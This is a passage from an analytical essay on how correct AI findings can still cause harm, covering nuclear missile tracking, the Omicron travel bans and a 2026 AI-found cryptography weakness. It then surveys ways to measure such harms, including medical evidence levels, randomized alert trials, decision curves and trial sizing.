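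In a crisis, a leader may think the other side is about to attack anyway. Let *q* be the probability of that, and suppose each missile launched destroys one city. If the leader waits, their side loses an average of 100*q* cities. If they strike first, it loses an average of ten cities when the strike destroys each launcher with probability 0.9, and one city when the probability is 0.99. Under the earlier rule, acting is worthwhile if *q* is greater than *H*/*B*, so the threshold for striking first is a 10% chance of enemy attack in the first case and 1% in the second.

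In medicine, the scanner's extra findings did harm because they were less likely to matter. Better missile tracking is dangerous because it reduces the downside of acting, so a weaker suspicion seems enough to justify it.

The country with the launchers can make the same calculation. If it expects to lose 99 of them, it has a reason to fire early or to let local commanders fire without orders. Its rival knows this and raises its estimate of *q*. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that even governments with purely defensive aims would feel this pressure, and that the resulting war might not involve any AI weapons.

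The sum counts only the attacker's own cities, which is a monstrous way to decide. It leaves out everyone the first strike would kill and any retaliation by the victim's allies. A leader who cared about these would need to be much surer before attacking, but better tracking would still make a first strike more attractive.

The tracker may cause harm even if it doesn't work. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, held workshops with nuclear and AI experts for their 2018 report *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* They concluded that AI could upset nuclear stability by 2040 even with modest technical progress, partly because a country might act on an exaggerated idea of what its rival's AI can do. That harm would come from a false belief rather than from a correct output.

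Lieber and Press accept that US counterforce weapons could start arms races and encourage pre-emptive attacks, but they don't conclude that the United States should stop improving them. They think the weapons could also deter weaker countries from starting wars and limit the damage if deterrence fails.

### Reasons to doubt that a first strike would work

A country that fears for its launchers can build decoys, dig tunnels or buy more launchers. If an attack has a 0.99 chance of destroying each launcher, the chance that none survives falls from 37% with 100 launchers to 13% with 200. It rises to 61% with 50, which is why Lieber and Press worry about further cuts in nuclear arsenals.

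Large countries also have more room to hide. Lieber and Press showed how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads. But Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, notes that they admit in a footnote that the results don't carry over directly to Russia or China. Submarines are even harder to assess, because navies keep their tracking abilities secret. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object that Lieber and Press give no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines are becoming vulnerable.

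The assumption of independence is also unrealistic, because a storm, a jammed satellite or a software fault could hide many launchers at once. The attacker could never fully test the tracking system against a real enemy beforehand. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the whole system fails and every launcher survives, and that otherwise the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher. The chance that none survives falls only from 37% to 33%, but the average number of survivors rises from one to about 11.

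Correlation isn't always reassuring, though. If 0.99 is the average for a system that works perfectly 99% of the time and fails completely the other 1%, the average number of survivors is still one, but the chance that none survives is 99%.

*Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes the view of some optimists that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. Some historical evidence supports this view. Ludvik says that great powers have considered disarming attacks on small nuclear powers in several crises but have never carried one out. During parts of the Cold War, the United States could trail every Soviet missile submarine at sea, and it did not attack. However, the Soviet Union also had missiles on land.

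That record is comforting but short. If each such crisis had a 5% chance of ending in a disarming strike, ten crises would still pass without one about 60% of the time.

Detection can also make war less likely. The arms control treaties that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 relied on satellites to check compliance, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. A country that can count its rival's missiles has less reason to assume the worst. Geist and Lohn thought AI might reduce distrust if the nuclear powers adapted to it.

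The same satellites can serve both inspectors and attackers, but the two need different information. An inspector wants to know how many launchers exist and can wait weeks for the answer, while an attacker needs each one's location within minutes. An agreement could in principle allow counting and limit live tracking, although it's hard to see how anyone would verify the limit.

The nuclear argument shows how correct outputs could contribute to a catastrophe, but not how likely that is. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that the scenario's plausibility "remains to be seen". The danger looks greatest when a country with a small arsenal faces a much stronger enemy, as North Korea does. A reliable disarming strike against the largest nuclear powers still seems a long way off.

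### The false alarm of 1983

The best-known near miss with a nuclear warning system came from an error. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the sensors.

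Petrov's case supports sceptics who worry more about errors than about correct outputs. He prevented harm by distrusting the machine, and with a more accurate system he would not have had to make that decision.

But if one country can accurately track another's missiles, a false alarm in the second country could be more dangerous. A country that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike has to decide whether to launch them before the enemy's warheads land. Petrov's reasoning would also be less convincing in a country with only a few launchers, since an enemy who knew where they all were might need only five missiles to destroy them. A correct output and an error would both have contributed to a war that started this way.

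### Travel bans after the Omicron warning

On 24 November 2021, South Africa told the World Health Organization (WHO) about a new coronavirus variant, which the WHO named Omicron two days later. The finding was correct, and South Africa shared it within days. Scientists had found the variant by sequencing the virus's genes, not with AI, but an AI system that spots outbreaks would put a government in the same position.

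Britain announced the next day that it would suspend flights from six countries in southern Africa, and the European Union, the United States and others soon imposed restrictions too. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that this amounted to punishing the country for its skill at detecting variants. The South African scientist Tulio de Oliveira warned that the loss of flights could leave laboratories short of the chemicals they needed for sequencing.

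The bans came too late to keep Omicron out. Dutch officials later found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa reported the variant. Britain dropped its restrictions within three weeks because the variant was already spreading at home. At best, the bans gave countries some extra time for booster vaccinations.

A catastrophe could come later if another government saw what happened to South Africa and did not report a deadlier virus. Governments have reasons to hide outbreaks. Peru reported a cholera epidemic in 1991 and lost hundreds of millions of dollars in trade and tourism. Chinese officials concealed the extent of the SARS outbreak in early 2003, though perhaps more out of political secrecy than fear of trade or travel bans.

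South Africa's behaviour is evidence against the idea that travel restrictions deter countries from reporting variants. Britain and other countries restricted travel from South Africa after it reported the Beta variant in December 2020, yet it still reported Omicron promptly. In 2022 its scientists reported two more variants, BA.4 and BA.5. But South Africa has independent scientists who publish quickly, so its government would struggle to keep a variant secret. A more secretive government might respond differently, and if it succeeded in hiding an outbreak, researchers who count reports would miss it.

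Travel bans could backfire if fear of them leads governments to hide outbreaks, and a rough calculation shows how common this would have to be. Suppose a ban delays a virus's arrival by one week, and fear of bans makes one government in ten hide an outbreak for four weeks. On average, the bans gain one week and lose 0.4 weeks. They would backfire only if more than one government in four hid its outbreak. However, a week at the start, when officials might still contain the virus, could be worth much more than a week after it has reached several continents. If an early week is worth ten later ones, the bans backfire once more than one government in 40 hides its outbreak.

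The response to Omicron shows that governments will quickly penalise a country for an accurate warning. It doesn't show that the penalty made anyone hide a later outbreak, so it is modest evidence for a catastrophic risk. Rich countries could guard against this risk at little cost by compensating any country that loses money by reporting an outbreak early.

### The weaknesses in encryption

Encryption protects bank accounts, private messages and software updates, and it relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models.

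The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Neither they nor the government named the affected algorithms. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that they also didn't say whether the discoveries broke those algorithms completely or only weakened the assumptions behind them.

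On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which is used in some of the newer "post-quantum" standards that are designed to resist future quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical. On Wednesday the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to post-quantum standards faster, citing secret discoveries by AI companies. The joint statement later explained that these discoveries were unrelated to the lattice attack and didn't affect the new standards, but by then many people had confused the discoveries with the attack.

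The official warnings on Wednesday also seemed to contradict each other. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA told operators to "immediately accelerate" the change, while a joint statement from the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Few frightened investors would have worked out that both can be true. A weakness that is harmless today is still a reason to hurry, because spies can collect encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the encryption.

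People guessed at what was missing. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and told people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two of the most common kinds of encryption (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda thought that common elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker but that RSA might be fine for now. Online rumours went much further, and some people expected banks to become vulnerable within days. By Saturday a US official was telling reporters that "people don't need to hoard food" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

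Cryptocurrencies, which depend on encryption, fell sharply. Bitcoin dropped almost 14% at one point on Thursday, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day*, reports that it fell 29%, from a peak of $61,243 on Tuesday to a low of $43,303 on Saturday. By Saturday morning, the total value of cryptocurrencies had fallen by $203 billion in 24 hours and by more than $420 billion in a week. The companies published their joint statement later that day, so it can't have caused those losses.

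Much of the fall may not count as harm from a bad response, because a currency should be worth less if the encryption behind it is weaker than people thought. Investors were also expecting higher interest rates. Many had borrowed to buy cryptocurrency, and more than 500,000 traders had their positions closed as prices fell. Those forced sales probably pushed prices lower than the news alone justified, but nobody can tell how much lower while the details are secret.

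### Managing a dangerous discovery

The finders handled the most important decisions well. Two companies had found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too, so saying nothing would have been risky. Publishing the methods would have been worse, because nobody can patch a mathematical weakness, and organisations need years to replace the systems it affects. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 gave government agencies until 2035 to finish replacing theirs, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

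Rivals can infer from even a vague warning that there is something to find. That is probably worth accepting to get thousands of organisations to act, but the officials who issued the warning could have explained it much better. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that panic is an expensive way to upgrade computer systems. He wants the government to brief outside cryptographers and let them talk, and to have NIST, the civilian standards agency, speak for it instead of the NSA.

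His point about the NSA matters because the agency has a conflict of interest. It protects American secrets but also breaks other countries' codes, so it may benefit from a weakness that endangers everyone else. There is no public evidence that it delayed the warning for this reason.

The government may also want fewer such discoveries. A Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites two unnamed people who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. The agency was reportedly considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see important findings first. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA has disputed reports that it asked for a pause.

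In mathematics, restraint would mean pausing the research. But other people could continue it, just as they can keep looking for software flaws, and foreign laboratories wouldn't have to stop when American companies did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nevertheless thinks the government is right to decide how this research happens. A short pause while organisations replace their encryption might help if the American companies are well ahead, but a long one would mostly leave defenders knowing less than attackers.

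So far, people have managed this dangerous finding without a known catastrophe, and no one has publicly reported an attack that used the weaknesses. That could still change if the methods leak or somebody rediscovers them before most systems have moved. Outsiders can't say how bad that would be because the methods are secret.

The companies were also lucky that there was already something safer to switch to. Cryptographers had spent years preparing new standards because they feared quantum computers, and NIST published the first of them in 2024. If AI finds an equally serious weakness in something that has no replacement, telling the right people first won't be enough.

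## How evaluations could measure these harms

Nobody can say how much of the fall in cryptocurrency prices was due to the warning about encryption, and few people try to measure the harm that follows more ordinary AI findings. Evaluators usually record only what a system found, although medical researchers worked out decades ago what else to measure.

### Six levels of evidence

Fryback and Thornbury set out six levels of evidence for medical scans in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (1991). Success at each level is necessary for success at the next, but doesn't guarantee it.

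| Level | What evaluators measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | Whether the scanner or software works reliably | The software gives the same answer twice |
| 2. Accuracy | How well the results match the truth | Sensitivity and specificity |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Whether doctors change their diagnosis | Radiologists' readings with and without AI |
| 4. Treatment | Whether doctors change the patient's care | Drugs stopped after a kidney alert |
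| 5. Patient outcomes | Whether patients live longer or better | Deaths within 90 days |
| 6. Society | Whether the benefits justify the costs | Cost per year of healthy life gained |

A false positive counts against a system at level 2, but an overdiagnosed cancer looks like a success through level 4. In the thyroid case at the start, the harm appears only at level 5.

Most published evaluations of radiology AI do not measure effects on patients. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) looked for published evidence on 173 AI products sold in Europe in March 2023, and found none for about a third of them. Among the 421 papers added since an earlier review in 2020, 57% measured the software's accuracy on its own, and only about 24% reached level 3 or higher. Some of those only compared radiologists' readings with and without the software, without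 measuring how patients fared. The review ended before the MASAI and PRAIM results came out, but Antonissen and colleagues say that evidence of this kind is still mostly limited to breast imaging.

*Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* adds a seventh level for assessing whether a system works in the particular hospital that wants to use it. The kidney alerts are a good reason to assess this, since the same alert may have had different effects in different hospitals.

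### What AI developers measure

Developers of general-purpose models mostly measure the equivalent of level 2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, up from 60.5 for an earlier model. This benchmark scores answers to medical questions from clinicians. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, the company's health evaluations also check whether an answer tells people to seek care when they should. These evaluations score the advice but don't measure whether anyone followed it or what happened at the clinic.

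The system card also describes a "deployment simulation", in which OpenAI tested the new model on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and looked for misbehaviour. This is a good way to predict the model's behaviour, but not how a hospital or police force will use its output.

Some evaluations come closer to measuring these harms. Wu and colleagues' benchmark rates the potential harm of the actions a model recommends, and their randomized study measured changes in doctors' written plans, but not in real patients' care.

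Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks what happens to software flaws after its models find them. In May 2026, the dashboard listed 1,596 reported vulnerabilities and 97 known fixes, or about 6%, according to a post on a security mailing list run by Openwall (2026). By 2 November, the company had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, who had acknowledged 3,635 and fixed 629, or about 12% of those reported. The share fixed had doubled, but the number not known to be fixed had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

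Many of those reports were recent, and some of the flaws may not need fixing, so the backlog isn't a count of dangerous flaws. The figures also leave out the hours maintainers spent and any fixes that broke something. Even so, the dashboard measures part of the downstream response, which a capability score can't do.

### Unsafe routes to a correct diagnosis

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ClinTraj, an audit of the decisions an AI system makes on the way to a diagnosis. The study divided 300 cases into checkpoints. At each one, the AI had only the evidence available by then and recommended tests, treatment or discharge. People with clinical backgrounds rated the potential harm of each decision in a sample of cases, and senior physicians settled their larger disagreements.

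| Source of cases | Checkpoints per case | Acceptable final diagnoses reached through a potentially harmful decision (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese teaching hospital | 4.8 | 55.2% (42.9–66.9%) |
| An American hospital database | 5.8 | 76.2% (59.5–87.5%) |
| A public set of written cases | 2.7 | 39.6% (25.8–55.3%) |

An AI system can get the diagnosis right after giving advice that could have hurt the patient. A case counts as unsafe if any decision in it is unsafe, so cases with more decisions have more chances to be counted. If each decision had an independent 20% chance of being unsafe, 49% of cases with three decisions would count as unsafe, and 67% of cases with five. That may explain part of the difference between the sources, although the mix of AI systems also differed.

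The most common failure was leaving out an urgent action, which accounted for 42% of the failures physicians identified in the Chinese hospital's cases. The audit is therefore mainly evidence about omissions by AI. It measures unsafe routes to a correct answer, not harm from acting on one. Its ratings describe what could have happened, because no patient received the care the AI recommended.

ClinTraj would also miss overdiagnosis. The raters knew each patient's final diagnosis and judged decisions against it. If that diagnosis was thyroid cancer, they would probably rate an operation as appropriate, even if the tumour would never have grown.

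One part of the audit relates more closely to harm from correct outputs. When an AI made its first serious mistake, the researchers either rejected its decision without explanation or told it what was wrong and what to do instead. Explanations fixed 73.6% of the mistakes, compared with 24.8% for bare rejections. But a new, unrelated and potentially harmful problem followed 30.2% of the explanations, compared with 19.7% of the rejections. Few of the explanations contained a risk themselves. Chen and colleagues suspect that the AI kept relying on advice that was right when given but had since become outdated.

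### Withholding alerts at random

The kidney trials measured the response to correct alerts by hiding half of them. Other hospitals could test most alerts the same way, in two stages.

In the first stage, the software runs silently, recording its findings without showing them to anyone who treats patients. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) explains that a hospital can use this period to check accuracy on its own patients, compare groups of patients and estimate how many alerts staff will get. Silent running also shows what happens to flagged people under current care, before the alerts can change their outcomes, but it can't show whether the alerts will help.

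In the second stage, a computer randomly selects which alerts to show, as in the kidney trials, and researchers compare what happens when alerts are shown with what happens when they are withheld.

If a trial of alerts randomizes patients, one doctor will see alerts for some patients and not others, and may start to look for the same problem in everyone. That would make the alerts seem less effective than they are. *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* partly avoided this problem by randomizing doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants rather than patients.

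Comparing patients whose alerts are visible with patients whose alerts are hidden wouldn't reveal all the harm from alert fatigue. Suppose a nurse spends an hour a day on alerts and has less time for everyone on the ward. Both groups suffer equally, so the comparison would miss this harm. To detect it, researchers would have to randomize whole wards or hospitals and count outcomes among all their patients, including those who never had an alert.

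Asking each patient for consent can be impractical. *A Case Report in Using a Laboratory-Based Decision Support Alert* describes a study of a risk model for autoimmune disease, in which researchers expected to randomize at least 2,000 people a year. An ethics board waived consent because the risk was minimal and everyone could still receive ordinary care. That reasoning would be much weaker if researchers withheld an alert about a probable lung cancer. Researchers can fairly withhold an alert only when they don't know whether acting on it helps.

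Hospitals also have little guidance on silent running. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, cites research that found no formal guidance on how to do it and wide variation in how researchers report it.

### Same finding, different response

A trial that hides alerts measures the combined effect of the finding and the response to it. To find out which response is best, researchers have to give everyone the same finding and vary the response.

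An American trial called mPROVEN comes close. Gellad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges*, describe software that estimates a patient's risk of an opioid overdose. After running it silently for four months, they randomly assigned primary care practices to one of three arrangements:

- Doctors see nothing new.
- Doctors see a flag saying that the patient is at elevated risk.
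- Doctors see the flag and also get prompts, for example to prescribe naloxone, which reverses overdoses, or to explain why they are prescribing a high dose of opioids.

Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of the prompts. But the researchers designed the trial mainly to compare the last group with the first, a comparison that combines the effects of the flag and the prompts. For planning, they assumed that 17.3% of patients would have naloxone with the flag alone and 20.7% with both the flag and the prompts. With about 270 patients in each group, a trial would usually miss a difference that small. The results are due by mid-2027.

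A fuller design would compare four groups: alert only, response team only, both, and neither. Suppose deaths per 1,000 patients were 50 with neither, 50 with the alert alone, 46 with the team alone and 40 with both. The alert would then prevent no deaths on its own but six per 1,000 patients when added to a team. The New Jersey hospitals introduced both together, so nobody could learn this from their results.

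### Phased rollouts

Hospitals often won't randomize patients but will introduce software gradually. If they choose the order at random, the rollout can serve as a trial. Each month, researchers compare hospitals that have the software with hospitals still waiting for it.

Comparing hospitals within each month matters because outcomes also change for reasons unrelated to the alert. Suppose the death rate falls from 5% to 4% over a year because of a milder flu season. If every hospital switched on the alert halfway through, a before-and-after comparison would make the alert look responsible for the fall. In a phased rollout, the death rate would also fall at hospitals still waiting for the alert, so researchers could see that the alert hadn't caused the change.

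Phased rollouts work less well if something unusual happens after most hospitals have switched, because few are left for comparison. They also end with every hospital using the software, so they can't measure slow harms such as overdiagnosis.

Poursoltan and colleagues also recommend comparing people just above and just below the cut-off for an alert, as the Wisconsin dropout study did. This method is especially useful for correct outputs because the people near the cut-off are the ones a change in it would affect. If those just above do no better than those just below, the hospital can probably raise the cut-off without losing much. The comparison doesn't show whether acting on the highest scores helps.

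### Following up marginal findings

Whether upgrading to a better detector helps depends on the extra findings it makes, so evaluators should track those separately. They can run the old and new systems on the same people and mark each finding that only the new one makes. If treatment can reasonably wait, they can randomly assign some people with these findings to immediate treatment and others to regular checks.

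Following people who have regular checks also lets researchers estimate *q*, the chance that a finding will cause harm if nobody acts. A small group can be enough. If *q* were 5%, the chance that none of 59 findings caused harm would be 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or just under 5%. So if researchers follow 59 marginal findings and none becomes dangerous, they can be fairly confident that *q* is below 5%. To be as confident that *q* is below 1%, they would need 299 such findings.

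These harms are hard to measure because a slow cancer may take 20 years to cause trouble, and by then the hospital will have replaced the AI software many times. Patients who agree to wait may also have safer tumours than those who refuse. And if doctors treat every tumour that grows, researchers won't learn which ones would have stopped growing.

Some hospitals could get a faster answer by running the new software on mammograms from ten years ago and checking what happened to women with spots that nobody noticed at the time. Nobody has to withhold anything, because the decisions have already been made. But a woman with no later diagnosis may still have an undetected tumour, or may have moved away.

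### Decision curves

Decision curve analysis puts useful and useless findings on a single scale. Its formula is

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*<sub>t</sub>/(1 − *p*<sub>t</sub>)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives, and *n* the number of people tested. The threshold *p*<sub>t</sub> is the lowest chance of disease at which treatment is worthwhile. At a threshold of 10%, the fraction at the end is 1/9, so nine unnecessary treatments cancel out one useful one. Evaluators repeat the calculation for a range of thresholds because people disagree about how bad an unnecessary treatment is.

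The answer depends on what counts as a true positive. Suppose the two detectors from the earlier calculation each tested 1,000 people. The old one made 50 findings, of which 20 mattered, and the new one made 100, of which 22.5 mattered on average. All the findings were cancers. If every cancer counts as a true positive, the net benefit at any threshold is 50 per 1,000 people for the old detector and 100 for the new one, which makes the new one look twice as good.

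The table counts only the cancers that mattered as true positives and the harmless ones as false positives.

| Threshold | Net benefit of old detector, per 1,000 people | Net benefit of new detector, per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19.4 | 20.9 |
| 5% | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| 10% | 16.7 | 13.9 |
| 20% | 12.5 | 3.1 |

The new detector is now better only for people who would accept treatment for a cancer with less than a 5% chance of harming them. Showing this threshold is the most useful thing a decision curve can do, because people can then debate how much overtreatment they will accept instead of which detector is better.

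A hospital can easily calculate net benefit while the software runs silently, but it will probably have to use the first definition, because nobody knows yet which cancers matter. The formula also assumes that doctors treat everyone above the threshold and no one else, but this is often untrue.

### Simulating the institution

Before anyone uses a system, evaluators can estimate some harms by simulating how people will respond to its findings. They specify what happens after each kind of finding and how many findings the institution can handle. Then they feed in the results of a silent run and count how many people would be treated, have to wait or be hurt.

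For example, suppose a clinic can do 20 biopsies a week and its old software leads to 15 a week. New software leads to ten more, all for real abnormalities. After six months (26 weeks), 130 people are waiting, and each new patient waits six and a half weeks. One of them is a woman with a dangerous tumour. The old software would also have found it, and she would have had her biopsy within days. If the clinic had offered five of the ten extra people each week a repeat scan instead, it would have no queue.

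A simulation like this can reveal a bottleneck or show which assumptions matter most, but it can't show whether people will follow the rule. In Colorado, child protection teams didn't simply investigate the families with the highest scores, so a simulation that assumed they would might have predicted the wrong result.

Language models could play the doctors or police officers, but trusting them would be risky. In the ClinTraj audit, a language model rated 50% of decisions potentially unsafe, while human raters gave that rating to 23.5%. People aren't a perfect standard either. When ten raters judged the same 50 mistakes, they agreed on whether the potential harm was serious only slightly more often than chance would predict.

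### The cost of measuring outcomes

Trials that measure serious outcomes have to be very large because those outcomes are rare. In MASAI, interval cancers fell from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women. The number of people each group would need to detect a real fall of that size is

*n* = (*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

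Here *p*<sub>1</sub> is 0.00176 and *p*<sub>2</sub> is 0.00155. For the usual 5% significance level, the first *z* is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, the second is 0.84. This gives

*n* = 7.84 × 0.0033045 / 0.00021² ≈ 590,000

So the trial would need almost 1.2 million women. With about 53,000 in each group, MASAI had only about a 13% chance of detecting such a fall. Topol mentions an American trial, PRISM, with 400,000 women. If it split them evenly and cancer rates were the same, its chance of detecting the fall would be about 37%.

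The formula divides by the square of the difference, so a trial needs far fewer women to detect a larger effect. Detecting a fall twice as large would take about 138,000 women per group. ScreenTrustMRI reduced the number further by randomizing only women whom the software rated high-risk. A trial needs only about 520 women per group to detect the fall that ScreenTrustMRI found, from 26.1 to 4.8 early detection failures per 1,000.

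Where possible, evaluators comparing an old and a new screening system should randomize only people for whom the two systems disagree. Most people get the same result from both, so including them adds to the cost of a trial without adding much information. Researchers would learn less from this design about effects on everyone else, such as longer queues.

*AI as an intervention* recommends using silent trials and old records to choose the most promising system before paying for a randomized trial. This is sensible because few institutions could afford a large trial for every software update.

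### When substitute outcomes mislead

Researchers can also save money by measuring a surrogate, a substitute outcome that is more common or appears sooner than the one they care about. For example, they can count interval cancers instead of deaths from breast cancer. However, a bad surrogate can hide serious harm.

In the best-known failure, doctors acted on accurate findings. In the 1980s, they knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the beats. A randomized trial called CAST then tested two of these drugs in patients whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. Within about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The extra beats did predict death, but the drugs caused deaths in another way.

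Surrogate outcomes such as interval cancers can't reveal overdiagnosis, so evaluators who use them to measure benefit need a separate measure of harm, such as surgical complications per 1,000 people screened.

The overdose trial has a similar weakness. Gellad and colleagues chose safer prescribing as the main outcome because overdoses are too rare to compare in a trial of that size. A patient gets one point for having naloxone, one for a low opioid dose and one for not taking opioids together with certain sedatives. A patient whose doctor suddenly stopped their opioids would get the last two points, although stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal and leave the patient in severe pain. The trial also counts emergency visits and hospital stays, which might reveal some of that harm.

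A surrogate is safer when earlier trials have shown that improving it also improves the real outcome. The surrogate should also be able to get worse when the response does harm.

### What institutions should report

Large trials will never cover every detector, but any institution that uses one could publish a few basic figures. There is no agreed standard for this. UCSF's *New Mammography Tools* describes a call by three researchers for a clear standard just for mammography. A minimum set could look like this:

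| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, judged against the system's stated claim and the claim people act on | A correct flag for "describes violence" may be a false alarm for "likely attacker" |
| Findings per 1,000 people, and how many the old arrangement would have missed | Marginal findings are the most likely to do more harm than good |
| What people did about each finding, including nothing | The same finding can lead to a repeat scan or an operation |
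| Waiting times, unanswered findings and staff hours | Extra findings can delay help for people who need it most |
| Serious harm from the response, with correct findings and false alarms counted separately | A more accurate system would prevent only the harm from false alarms |
| Missed cases and findings that nobody followed up | Otherwise an institution could look safe by doing nothing |
| Final outcomes for everyone covered, compared with a similar group without the system | Only a comparison can show whether the system helped |

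Institutions already record much of this, though the last row is hard to measure. The other rows wouldn't prove that a system helps, but they would show what to investigate. OpenAI's count of police referrals includes neither the harm nor the outcomes.

The figures could also mislead. A hospital that treats sicker patients will report more harm, and a police force that rarely checks on people after a visit will report less. Outsiders should use the figures to find problems rather than to rank institutions.

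### Who should do the measuring

In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked how it should measure the performance of medical AI in real use. According to Healthcare Dive, the FDA received more than 100 comments, and the commenters disagreed about who should do the measuring.

Hospitals want manufacturers to monitor AI devices after sale. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) argues that vendors must be accountable for the tools they sell, and that hospitals often can't see why a tool gives a particular result. Some rural hospitals don't have the staff to monitor AI at all. Manufacturers' groups replied that the FDA should rely on its existing rules. One, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, said models that don't change after sale may not need monitoring.

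That argument makes some sense for errors, although a fixed model can become less accurate when the patient population changes. It doesn't work for correct outputs, because they can start leading to harm when a clinic begins to operate on findings it used to leave alone, even if the model stays the same.

The American Hospital Association's proposal has a similar gap. It would add categories to reports of harm for problems such as a mismatch between a model's training data and the patients it is used on, but a needless operation after a correct finding wouldn't fit any of them. The proposal would also have the FDA leave out decision support tools that doctors can check for themselves, which could exclude some of the alerts that most need a trial.

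Patients came closest to asking for the right measurements. Andrea Downing, who runs a patients' rights group, told the FDA that patients experience an AI failure as "extra visits, extra tests" and confusion about their care. She was talking about devices that fail, but patients can have the same experience after a correct finding.

Neither the developer nor the hospital can measure these harms alone. A developer can build in ways to run the software silently or withhold its output at random, and can compare results across many customers, but it usually can't see what happened to the patients. A hospital has those records but may have too few patients to draw conclusions from them. Both may also profit from extra treatment, or at least benefit from the gratitude of patients who believe the software saved them.

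The fairest arrangement is probably for developers to pay for most of the measurement and supply the tools, for hospitals to record responses and outcomes, and for an independent body to combine and publish the results. A rural hospital with 50 flags a year could then contribute data to findings it couldn't produce alone.
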